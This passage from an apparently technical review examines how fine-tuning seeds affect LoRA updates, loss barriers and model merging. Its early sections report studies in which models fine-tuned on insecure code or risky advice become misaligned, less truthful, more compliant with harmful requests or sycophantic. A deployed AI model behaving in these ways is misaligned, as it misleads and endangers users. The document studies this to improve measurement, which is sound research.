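The study's seeds differed most strikingly in truthfulness, measured with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had fully learned to write insecure code by step 20 without a significant loss of truthfulness. With the other, its truthfulness fell significantly after step 3, when it had learned only 6% of the task. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar split between its seeds. These results also depend on a significance threshold, but the gaps in timing are large. With the seed that narrowly missed significance on the misalignment test, Llama-3.1-70B still became less truthful, so relying on one test is risky.

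*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained five models for each combination of base model and dataset, changing only the seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more willing to comply with harmful requests in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. The harmfulness score varied most for a Llama model with about a billion parameters, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82.

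Seeds may matter less when the training data are close to the behavior being tested. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly misaligned. Fine-tuning directly on sycophantic conversations is probably more like training on the medical advice, at least for the kinds of sycophancy in the data. But only seven of the 12 medical-advice models also became less truthful, so training that reliably produces one behavior can still produce another with only some seeds.

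### Attempts to find a different solution

If the data leave the behavior open, some change to training should produce a different outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to try to move the model into another solution. They then looked for a run that both fit the training data better than another run and was much better aligned.

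They found no strong example. The largest such gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale on a set of 24 questions, but it was only about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful topics. Runs with lower training loss tended to be less aligned, with a correlation of 0.84 on the larger set, so how well a run had learned the financial advice predicted most of its broader behavior.

This is evidence against large differences in average misalignment, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule instead of comparing seeds. They also acknowledge that their runs might have reached different solutions that all produce misalignment.

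Two runs with the same average score could still misbehave in response to different prompts. The 17-point gap came from 100 answers to each of the 24 questions, so random variation in a model's responses should account for only a few points of it. The runs probably behaved differently on those questions, even if such differences mostly cancel out over a larger set.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that superficial features of the data can affect the results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

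One study concludes that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work claimed, though this does not mean it is absent. The study did not compare seeds, but its result shows why the training examples must stay fixed when the seed changes. If one run used longer answers than another, the length could alter both the measured trait and any direction researchers extracted from that run.

### What a shared base model contributes

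Changing the pretraining seed allows more variation than changing the fine-tuning seed. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released 45 new pretraining runs of the Pythia language models, in which the seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed with Kullback–Leibler divergence.

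Early in training, predictions converged across seeds as every model learned how common each token is. They diverged sharply when the models began to use context, even though each model was still getting better at predicting text. After that, predictions slowly converged again across seeds for the larger models, but never for the smallest. Predictions agreed more on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" than on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. By the end of training, predictions for rare tokens differed more than they had when the weights were random.

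Two fine-tunes of one base model skip this process. They start with the same way of using context and, with standard LoRA, make identical predictions before the first training step. Any difference between them must come from fine-tuning, which is comparatively short, so a shared base should reduce the variation, especially on prompts that fine-tuning hardly affects.

D'Amour and colleagues' results with BERT suggest that fixing the base model can reduce the variation on stress tests only modestly. For each test, they reported an F statistic, which compares the variation between pretraining seeds with the variation among fine-tunes of the same pretrained model. It would be about 1 if the pretraining seed made no difference. It was 4.95 for accuracy on HANS and 9.66 for the gender associations in the sentence-similarity task. With 20 fine-tunes per pretrained model, these values imply that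 the pretraining seed accounted for only about 16% and 30% of the variance, so most of the variance would have remained with a fixed base model.

These shares are rough because they come from only five pretraining runs, and they vary by test. For accuracy on a pronoun task, the pretraining seed's share was about 70%. BERT's new output layer may also have made the fine-tuning seed matter more than it would in a chat model.

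### Matching runs before comparing directions

Researchers should compare directions only between runs they have matched on behavior, including behavior outside the training distribution. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether two directions differ because the seeds produced the same trait in different ways or because the seeds produced different traits.

Checking whether different seeds learn the same behavior takes more than one overall score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is better understood as a pattern of changes across distinct behaviors, because a single rate doesn't show which behaviors changed. For sycophancy, researchers could measure agreement with false claims about arithmetic, medicine and politics, along with exaggerated praise and overall answer quality. They should also compare runs question by question.

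Jordan's split-half method can help separate real differences between seeds from noise. If the runs that are most sycophantic on half of the questions are also the most sycophantic on the other half, the seeds differ by more than chance. When runs learn at different speeds, comparing checkpoints where the trait is equally strong may be fairer than comparing checkpoints at the same step.

Comparing only seeds that learned the same behavior can hide the variation a study is meant to measure. If 6 of 20 seeds produce a model that flatters users only about arithmetic, dropping those six would make the training recipe look more predictable than it is. A study should report how many seeds produced each behavior, then compare directions within and between those groups. If directions agree within each group but not between groups, the seed affects the direction mainly by changing what the model learns.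 If they disagree within a group, models can behave the same on the study's tests and still have different directions.

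## How closely weight updates from different seeds agree

Two runs that show the same behavior may or may not have changed the weights in the same way. The most direct measurements of this come from models trained on mathematics and image classification, not on traits such as sycophancy. In those models, how closely the runs agree depends on which side of the update one compares.

### A seed test on mathematical reasoning

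*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev et al., 2026) compares six loss functions (the quantities that training tries to minimize) for fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters. The training data were about 40,000 math problems with worked solutions from a stronger model. One of the six is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate every solution, and another uses only the solutions with correct answers. Every run used rank-32 LoRA on four attention matrices in each of 36 layers, 144 in total.

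At first, all the runs used the same seed and so the same random A. Several losses produced almost the same update, possibly because they shared A, so Nikolich and colleagues repeated the training with a second seed and at three learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵.

| Pair of runs | Cosine between the whole updates |
|---|---|
| Imitating all solutions and imitating correct ones, same seed | 0.996 |
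| Same loss, different seeds | 0.07 at the lowest learning rate, 0.36 at the highest |
| Same loss and seed, learning rates ten times apart | About 0.55 |

Changing the seed rotated the update far more than switching between these two losses did, and almost all of the rotation was on the input side. The average absolute cosine across seeds was 0.99 for the leading output directions and 0.07 for the leading input directions. The input cosine rose with the learning rate, so 0.07 is presumably the value at the lowest learning rate.

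If two weight updates each have rank one, the cosine between them is the cosine between their output directions times the cosine between their input directions. Here that product is 0.99 × 0.07, or about 0.07, which matches the cosine between the whole updates at the lowest learning rate.

The two seeds also seem to have reached much the same solution. At the midpoint of the straight line between their updates, the loss was only 0.004 higher, so there was practically no loss barrier.

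With a shared seed, the input directions for every loss except DPO had cosines of 0.94 or more with one another. Most of this agreement probably came from the shared A, since using a new seed with the same loss cut it to 0.07. Nikolich and colleagues interpreted the agreement as evidence that these methods read from nearly the same input subspace. The DPO result also suggests that the shared A was responsible, because DPO's output direction had a cosine of only 0.11 with those of the other methods, while its input direction still had one of about 0.7.

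The test used only two seeds, which gives one pair for each setting and no estimate of how much the cosine varies between pairs. The second seed presumably changed the order of the data as well as A, and the study did not separate the two effects. The figure of 0.99 describes only the strongest output direction in each matrix. Agreement was looser across the top eight directions, with a median angle of 26 degrees, compared with 76 degrees for unrelated runs. The models also learned to solve math problems, a skill rather than a behavioral trait. Training on sycophantic conversations might change a model along several output directions of similar strength, which could make the leading one less stable across seeds.

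### Why the seed affects mainly the input side

The asymmetry follows from the formula for LoRA's first step, ΔW = −ηGAᵀA. Every seed starts from the pretrained model, so the gradient G depends only on the model and the data. (Different seeds may draw different first batches, but suppose for simplicity that G is the gradient over the whole dataset.)

The columns of GAᵀA are combinations of the columns of G, so the data determine which output directions the update can affect. Its rows are combinations of the rows of A, so the seed determines which input directions can influence the update's output.

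Suppose G has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), and a rank-1 adapter starts with A = (1, 1) for one seed and A = (1, −1) for another. Leaving out the factor −η, the first step gives:

| | A | B after the step (GAᵀ) | Update (GAᵀA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 4) | Rows (3, 3) and (4, 4) |
| Seed 2 | (1, −1) | (3, 4) | Rows (3, −3) and (4, −4) |

Both updates have the output direction (0.6, 0.8). Their input directions are at right angles, so the cosine between the updates is 0. The average of the two updates has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), which equals G.

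In a real model, the input directions of two seeds are almost but not quite at right angles. The expected cosine is easiest to work out when G has rank 1, so that G = σuvᵀ for an output direction u and an input direction v:

1. The first update is −ησu(AᵀAv)ᵀ. Its output direction is u for every seed, up to sign, and its input direction is AᵀAv.
2. Apart from a scale factor, AᵀA roughly projects v onto the space that the r rows of A span. A random r-dimensional space in d dimensions captures about r/d of the squared length of v, so the input direction has a cosine of about √(r/d) with v.
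3. Two seeds share only this component along v, because the rest of each input direction is random. The expected cosine between them is √(r/d) × √(r/d) = r/d.

In Qwen3-4B, the query, key and value matrices take inputs with 2,560 entries. At rank 32, the expected cosine is 32/2,560, or 0.0125. The cosine for a single matrix varies by about 0.02 around this value, so the effect would be visible only in an average over many matrices. The ratio is about the same for the whole update when G has a higher rank.

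Output directions can agree less across seeds when G has several strong components. Each column of GAᵀ is G times a random vector, so the update gets r random samples of G's output directions. At rank 32, a dominant direction should be clear, but a rank-1 adapter gets only one sample. If G had two equally strong output directions, two rank-1 adapters would start with random output directions in the same plane, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.64. The figure of 0.99 may therefore not apply to rank-1 adapters.

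*Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that the initialization causes the asymmetry. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, with five seeds to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. As in Ban and Ji's experiments, the trained B matrices were more alike across seeds than the A matrices. When they reversed the initialization, starting A at zero and B at random values, the A matrices were more alike instead. A fixed bias in language models toward certain output directions would not easily explain this reversal alone.

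Zhu and colleagues also found that choosing the input directions at random does little harm. When they froze A at its random values and trained only B, the model averaged 87.4 on a set of language tasks, compared with 87.2 for ordinary LoRA at the same rank. Freezing a random B and training A gave 85.1. To explain why a random A works, they consider an extreme case in which a layer's inputs vary in at most r dimensions. Almost any random A then preserves all the information in the inputs, and some B can reproduce whatever another adapter does, so very different input directions can work equally well.

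### Learning rate and training time

The measured cosines of 0.07 and 0.36 are more than five times and almost 30 times the first-step prediction of 0.0125, respectively. The prediction would hold for longer if A stayed fixed. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) shows that, with A frozen, the total update is exactly the sum of the gradients from every training step, each multiplied by the same AᵀA. In ordinary LoRA, A changes during training, in a direction that the seeds share.

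We can see why from the same rank-1 gradient. After the first step, B is a multiple of u(Av)ᵀ, so the gradient for A, BᵀG, is a multiple of (Av)vᵀ. Every row of A moves along v whatever the seed, so training gradually adds the same input direction to every seed's random starting values.

Liao and Yu (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates*, split the update in a way that makes this precise. If A₀ is the initial value of A, then

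BA = BA₀ + B(A − A₀)

The weight update splits exactly into two parts under any optimizer, including Adam. One part passes inputs through the random A₀, and the other through the learned change in A. In Liao and Yu's analysis, the random part grows in proportion to B's learning rate and the number of steps, while the learned part grows with both matrices' learning rates and the square of the number of steps. Raising both rates tenfold would therefore multiply the random part by 10 and the learned part by 100.

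This would explain why updates from different seeds in the math experiment agreed more closely at higher learning rates. It also suggests that longer training should increase agreement. The learned part still depends somewhat on the seed because B depends on A₀.

When Liao and Yu fine-tuned two Llama 3 models with the usual initialization, the random part of A was larger than the learned part. They propose starting A at much smaller values, which made the learned part dominate in the same models. They aimed to make training more stable and did not compare updates across seeds. If the argument here is right, smaller starting values should also make input directions agree better across seeds.

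Other methods choose A's starting values from the data. Zhang, Liu and Chen (2025), in *One-step full gradient suffices for low-rank fine-tuning, provably and efficiently*, studied a linear model that starts with the usual random A and zero B. They proved that B stays within the gradient's leading output directions at every step, while A has to align with the input directions during training. They instead compute the gradient once and start both matrices from its leading singular vectors. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) also argues for starting the adapter in line with the directions in which gradients consistently point during full fine-tuning. Starting every seed from nearly the same A removes the main source of disagreement. The instability of the input side thus comes from the standard setup, and nothing suggests that the trained behavior requires it.

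Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so its first step roughly follows the signs of the entries. For a rank-1 G, the output direction would then be the signs of u instead of u itself, but it would still be the same for every seed. With a higher-rank G, or over many steps, the direction may differ between seeds, so the formulas are more useful for explaining the asymmetry than for predicting particular cosines.

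### Agreement in image models

Updates from different seeds agreed more closely in Watanabe and colleagues' study of image classifiers. The researchers started from seven versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and trained rank-16 adapters on the query and value matrices. They used three seeds for each of eight tasks, such as recognizing traffic signs or textures. For the same base model and task, updates from different seeds had a mean absolute cosine of 0.424.

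Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026), in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, analyzed the same 168 adapters in more detail:

| Base model | Task | Pairs | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same, with different seeds | 168 | 0.424 |
| Same | Different | 1,764 | 0.014 |
| Different | Same | 1,512 | 0.0002 |

Random updates of the same rank and size had an average absolute cosine of 0.0003. The near-zero agreement between different base models is expected because separately pretrained models do not share a coordinate system. On the same base model, updates for the same task agreed about 30 times as closely as updates for different tasks, so effects common to any fine-tuning cannot account for most of the 0.424.

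The first-step formula does not explain why this figure is higher than those for Qwen3-4B. With rank 16 and 768 inputs, r/d is 0.021, only slightly more than 0.0125. Longer training may be part of the reason, since the image adapters went through their training data 4 to 76 times. But the models, data and adapted matrices also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause.

Two updates with a cosine of 0.424 are similar enough to be confused with each other. Kawamoto and colleagues tested whether they could detect a particular adapter inside a sum of several adapters. They could distinguish sums containing the adapter perfectly from sums without it. When the alternative sum instead contained a replacement adapter, trained on the same base model and task with a new seed, their best method detected only 52% of true cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

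Full fine-tuning has no random A, so it shows how much the remaining sources of randomness matter. Jang, Yun and Han, in *Model Stock* (2024), fully fine-tuned CLIP and other image models with several seeds each. Within a given layer and setup, the updates had nearly the same length, and the angle between any two of them was nearly the same. This angle was smaller for biases and the final classifier than for attention weights, and smaller for early and late layers than for middle ones. It also shrank as training went on.

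Removing A does not make the seeds agree completely, because the order of the data still matters, as presumably do the random crops and other alterations used in image training. Seeds also agree only partly in language models. Altaf measured subspace overlaps of 0.26 to 0.51 between full fine-tuning runs, well above chance but far from 1, though in at least one comparison the data changed along with the seed.

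### Splitting the update into shared and seed-specific parts

The constant angles that Jang and colleagues reported fit the earlier model, in which each run's direction is a part shared across seeds plus an independent error. Each update, scaled to length 1, can be written as m + e, where m is the shared part and e is specific to the run. If the run-specific parts are at right angles to m and to one another, the dot product of two updates is |m|², because all the other terms are zero. Since the updates have length 1, this dot product is also their cosine c, so the shared part has a squared length of c and each run-specific part has a squared length of 1 − c.

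One run has a cosine of √c with the shared part. Averaging N runs leaves m as it is and cuts the squared length of the seed-specific remainder to (1 − c)/N. The cosine between the average and m is

√(c / (c + (1 − c)/N))

| Setting | Pairwise cosine c | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | Runs needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, lowest learning rate | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 123 |
| Qwen3-4B, highest learning rate | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 17 |
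| CLIP image classifiers | 0.424 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 13 |

*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* reports an average cosine of 0.026 between weight updates from different seeds. At that average, the update from a single run would have a cosine of 0.16 with the part shared across seeds.

Jang and colleagues used the same geometry to get as close as possible to the center of all the fine-tuned models without training dozens of them. They averaged a few models and moved the result part of the way back toward the pretrained model, keeping Nc/(1 + (N − 1)c) of the distance, which is the square of the formula above. When the runs agree poorly, much of their average is seed-specific, so the method moves it further back toward the pretrained model.

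Kawamoto and colleagues point out that, for independent seeds, the expected cosine between two runs' updates equals the squared length of the average update, where each update is first scaled to unit length. A positive average cosine therefore always implies a shared part, so this part of the decomposition needs very little justification. Kawamoto and colleagues also proved that the average cosine is positive in a simplified model of LoRA with a constant gradient. Their proof does not cover individual pairs of runs or the final result of training with Adam.

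The numbers in the table also assume that every pair of seeds has about the same cosine, which would be wrong if the seeds fell into distinct groups. They depend on an accurate value of c, but each Qwen3-4B figure comes from one pair of seeds, and the CLIP figure is an average over 56 combinations of base model and task. The shared part is also specific to the training recipe, since changing only the learning rate, by a factor of ten, produced a Qwen3-4B update with a cosine of 0.55 to the original.

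Researchers with ten seeds could check the decomposition by splitting them into two groups of five, averaging the updates within each group, and comparing the two averages. If the decomposition holds, the averages should have a cosine of c/(c + (1 − c)/5), which is 0.79 for c = 0.424 and 0.27 for c = 0.07. Different groupings should give similar cosines unless the seeds fall into clusters, in which case the cosine will depend on how each grouping divides the clusters.

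In the first LoRA step, the part of the update shared across seeds is, up to scale, the step that full fine-tuning would have taken. Averaged over all random values of A, AᵀA is a multiple of the identity, so the average of GAᵀA is a multiple of G. The two updates in the small example likewise averaged to G. Later in training, this result is only a rough guide, because the gradient changes as the weights do.

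### What one run can recover

A single run can be enough to recover the leading output direction of an update. In the Qwen3-4B test, the leading directions from two seeds agreed at 0.99, so a second seed would have added almost nothing. This is more likely when one direction dominates the gradient and the adapter has a reasonably high rank. Checking it takes only one more training run with a different seed.

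Estimating the shared input direction usually requires averaging across runs. When the runs have the same output direction and updates of similar size, averaging the updates also averages their input directions, so the formula above applies to the input side too. With a pairwise cosine of 0.07, one run's input direction has a cosine of only about 0.26 with the shared direction. Someone who interprets a single run's input direction as "what the model learned to respond to" would mostly be interpreting the random values of A.

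Averages across seeds should use the products BA rather than the separate factors, because flipping the signs of both factors leaves the update unchanged. In the example with two seeds, seed 2 could equally well have ended with B = (−3, −4) and A = (−1, 1). The B matrices would then average to zero, so the product of the averaged factors would also be zero, but the updates would still average to G.

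The seed-specific part of an update is by definition absent from other runs, so no number of them can recover it. In the Qwen3-4B runs with a cosine of 0.07, this part made up about 93% of the squared length. It need not account for 93% of the update's effect, because updates with little in common can still have the same effect on ordinary text. When they do, their average has that effect too, and the seed-specific parts, meaning each run's difference from the average, contribute nothing to it. The negligible loss barrier is consistent with this explanation. At a cosine of 0.07, the midpoint between two updates of equal length is 27% shorter than either, because some of the seed-specific content cancels.

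The seed-specific part of a weight update could still affect responses to unusual prompts, because training encourages the runs to agree only on text like the training data. Two sycophantic models might therefore respond identically to questions like those in their training file, but differently to a prompt whose activations contain directions that the file rarely produced.

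## Whether different seeds reach the same low-loss region

In the math experiment with Qwen3-4B, the updates from two seeds pointed in quite different directions, yet there was almost no loss barrier between them. The low barrier is weaker evidence than it seems for both seeds having found the same solution.

### The loss barrier

Take two trained models with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and mix them in proportion α:

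θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

If L is the loss, the loss barrier is the largest value, for any α between 0 and 1, of

L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]

The part in brackets is the loss if it changed linearly from one model to the other, and the barrier measures how far the actual loss rises above that. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero (a "mode" is a low-loss solution), and researchers often say such models share a basin. For two fine-tunes of one base model, mixing the weights is the same as mixing the updates, because θ(α) = W₀ + αΔW₁ + (1 − α)ΔW₂.

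As an example, consider a tiny network with two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input x by a weight and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network adds the two outputs. With the weights (1, −1), it computes the absolute value of x, and with the weights (−1, 1) it does exactly the same. Mixing the two networks gives:

| α | Weights | Output for x = 1 or −1 | Squared error |
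|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

Both networks are perfect, but the barrier between them is 1. They differ only in the order of their hidden units, so swapping one network's units to match the other's, which is called permutation matching, removes the barrier. A layer with n hidden units has n! possible orders, and nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights end up with the same one. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) describes the hypothesis that mismatched orders account for the barriers between separately trained networks, and several studies that support it.

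Fine-tunes of one base model usually don't need their hidden units matched, because each unit starts out the same in every run. *Model Merging* (2026) gives this as part of the reason fine-tuned models connect much more easily than models trained from different seeds.

LoRA brings the problem back inside the adapter, where the r intermediate numbers have no common order or sign across seeds. Averaging the factors of two runs gives

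(½B₁ + ½B₂)(½A₁ + ½A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

The last two terms combine the inputs that one run selects with the outputs that the other run learned, a pairing that neither run trained. According to *LoRA Merging with SVD*, these cross-terms degrade performance, while averaging the products BA shows linear mode connectivity. If the two runs had the same A, averaging A and B separately would give the same result as averaging the products.

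Averaging the LoRA factors of separate runs can greatly reduce accuracy. In *CopRA*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained five CLIP adapters to recognize textures, each with a different seed and a different fifth of the data. The adapters had an average accuracy of 69%, but a model with their averaged factors reached only 54%. The data changed along with the seed, so the seed is not responsible for the whole drop. A reported barrier between LoRA runs is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers mixed the factors or their products.

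### From shared training to model soups

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied how data order affects where training ends up. They made two copies of a randomly initialized image classifier and trained them with different data orders and different random alterations to the images. For all but the smallest network, interpolating between the trained copies' weights raised the error to the level of guessing. They then tried training the network partway before copying it. When they made the copies after 3% of training for one small network and 20% for a larger one, interpolating raised the error by less than 2 percentage points, which is practically no barrier.

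When Frankle and colleagues gave copies of two of the networks a full training run from the point of copying, the results hardly changed, so the later copies' shorter time to drift apart does not explain the results. Early training evidently determines which region a network will end up in. Fine-tuning resembles late copying because every run starts from the same extensively trained model.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took an image classifier pretrained on ordinary photos and fine-tuned it on chest X-rays and on several other kinds of images, including quick sketches. They found no barrier between two models fine-tuned on the same data, but they did find one between two networks trained from scratch on that data, even when both started from the same random weights.

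If fine-tuned models share a low-loss region, averaging their weights might produce a good model. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP 72 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, and averaged the weights. They also made a "greedy soup" by adding models one at a time and keeping each only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average accuracy on five shifted datasets |
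|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Average of all 72 | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |

The 72 runs differed in learning rate, training length and other settings, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the seed. But it shows that many fine-tunes of one model can be close enough for their weights to be averaged, with a clear benefit on unfamiliar images. Wortsman and colleagues caution that a high learning rate can move a run into a different region, which is one reason to prefer the greedy version.

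*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) adds updates instead of averaging them. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the updates from fine-tuning on two tasks, the combined model is W₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂), where λ sets the strength. Such sums produce one model that is good at all the tasks. Since the updates come from different tasks, this shows that updates that combine well need not be the same. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) says merging works because the updates share a low-loss region and are nearly orthogonal, so they hardly interfere.

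A fine-tuning update can also work from a somewhat different starting point. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) took the update that turned the Llama 3.0 base model into a chat model and added it to the Llama 3.1 base model, whose score on an instruction-following test rose from 36% to 83%. The distance between starting points mattered in their experiments with checkpoints from one OLMo 2 model. Adding an update from a fairly recent checkpoint raised a later checkpoint's accuracy on math problems from 64.5% to 68.6%, but adding one from a much earlier checkpoint lowered it to 27.5%.

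### When fine-tunes fall into separate regions

Most early evidence for a single shared region came from image models. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found counterexamples in language models. They reused McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT models, which differ only in the fine-tuning seed, and compared the five best and five worst at resisting the word-overlap shortcut on HANS.

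Mixing two models from the same group of five did not raise the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, but mixing one model from each group did. All the models do about equally well on these examples, yet the increase in loss separated them by how they handle unfamiliar sentences.

Juneja and colleagues compared all 100 models using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the path between two models. They chose it because high loss at the endpoints can hide a barrier between them. Suppose the loss along a path starts at 0.5, falls to 0.3, climbs to 0.45, falls back to 0.3 and ends at 0.5. The barrier between the endpoints is zero because the loss never rises above 0.5, but the convexity gap is 0.15, from the stretch between the two low points. They grouped models with small gaps between them into two clusters, and repeated the analysis on models that detect duplicate questions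 (QQP) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA).

| Task | Models | Score on ordinary data, larger and smaller cluster | Score on the diagnostic test, larger and smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 100 | 84.4% and 83.9% | 30.1% and 9.6% |
| QQP (F1 score) | 100 | 0.879 and 0.872 | 0.436 and 0.424 |
| CoLA (correlation) | 48 | 0.601 and 0.600 | 0.537 and 0.576 |

The 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster treated a sentence as little more than an unordered set of words. They weren't simply worse, since models that avoided a different shortcut, based on grammatical phrases, also tended to be in this cluster. This is presumably because a model must be sensitive to grammar to use that shortcut. On QQP, Juneja and colleagues also tracked the clusters during training. Some models near the boundary moved into the larger cluster, but those near the center of either cluster became more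 entrenched, so longer training would probably not have brought the clusters together.

The evidence is weaker outside MNLI. The QQP clusters differ by only 0.012 on the diagnostic test, and ordinary scores separate them better. The smaller CoLA cluster contains a single model, which generalized best of all 48. Its run differed from the others only in the order of the data.

It is uncertain whether chat models would split in this way. Part of the split in BERT seems to come from the random output layer, which a chat model doesn't have. When Juneja and colleagues trained that layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model, the barriers shrank and the clusters mostly disappeared. They also tested RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but had much longer pretraining. The barriers between its fine-tunes were still about as large as those in BERT, but the fine-tunes formed no clear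 clusters. This suggests that barriers do not always separate models by behavior.

### Barriers as evidence of different mechanisms

Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. For example, a model that recognizes birds by their shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the sky behind them, because changing the background affects only the second.

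To test how loss barriers relate to the features a model relies on, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to each training image, in a position that indicated the correct label. Models trained on these images relied on the box. The researchers then fine-tuned them on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, there was no barrier between the model before and after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model still relied on the box whenever one was present. At a large learning rate, there was a barrier, and the fine-tuned model no longer relied on the box.

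They also used the observation to design a training method that pushes a model toward weights on the far side of a barrier and penalizes any difference between its activations with and without the box. In one setting, a model had 76% accuracy on images with no box after ordinary fine-tuning, but only 24% when the box was in a random position. With the new method, the accuracies were 74% and 73%.

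Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models have a loss barrier between them that no matching of hidden units can remove, the models must use different mechanisms. They show this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger ones. They don't claim the converse, that models without a barrier use the same mechanism. They point out that any mix of two solutions to a system of linear equations is also a solution, however differently the two work.

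A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, uses these results to argue that fine-tuning the largest language models probably depends on the seed. The argument has three steps:

1. Fine-tunes of BERT are often disconnected, while fine-tunes of models with longer pretraining, such as RoBERTa, are connected.
2. Connected models use similar mechanisms, so longer pretraining makes fine-tuning more consistent.
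3. The largest language models see most of their data only once and are still improving when pretraining stops, so in this respect they resemble BERT.

The author wrote the post in about two hours and labels it speculative. The first step of its argument overstates the RoBERTa result, since the barriers there were as large as in BERT, and the second relies on a converse that Lubana and colleagues do not claim. The negligible barrier in Qwen3-4B also counts against the conclusion, although that was one pair of LoRA runs on a model far smaller than the largest ones. The post's main prediction is still worth testing. A simple test would be to fine-tune several checkpoints from one pretraining run, with several seeds each, and see whether the barriers shrink as pretraining goes on.

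### Merging runs that differ only in the seed

*SeedLoRA* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) merges LoRA adapters trained on the same task with different seeds. The method first identifies and keeps what the adapters have in common, then fuses what is particular to each in a shared space. Liu and colleagues report that the merged adapter clearly outperforms single adapters in mathematics, programming and general instruction-following. A summary for general readers describes the results as matching or exceeding full fine-tuning.

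Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to "complementary strengths", meaning that each seed produces an adapter that is good at somewhat different things. If so, the seed-specific part of an update contains useful skills, and an analysis that keeps only the part shared across seeds would miss them.

The gains from averaging do not by themselves show that the seed-specific part contains a real skill. If that part were pure noise that slightly harmed the model, averaging would still help by shrinking it. Each seed would also get different questions right, since different noise causes different mistakes. A better test would add one run's seed-specific part to the average of many other runs. If the model then improved on the questions where that run had done well, the added part would contain a real skill.

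Results from other kinds of merging give some reason for caution. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) studied merging an adapter for a target task with adapters that other people had trained. Choosing the other adapters at random worked about as well as more sophisticated selection, so the benefit may have little to do with what those adapters had learned.

The seed-specific part can also do harm that a test of the trained skill would not detect. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) merged four specialized versions of one model by adding their updates, and repeated the merge with three different seeds for one of the specialists. At full strength, the merged model kept 74% to 79% of that specialist's gain with every seed. But the average over all four skills ranged from 42% to 66%, which implies that the other three skills kept an average of about 31% to 63% of their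 gains. The seeds therefore appear to differ in how much they disturb the other skills, but the evidence is only suggestive because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap.

### Why a missing barrier does not show a shared direction

Suppose the loss around the base model is shaped like a bowl, with its curvature given by a matrix H. If d is the difference between two updates, written as one long vector, then the loss at the midpoint is

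½(L₁ + L₂) − ⅛dᵀHd

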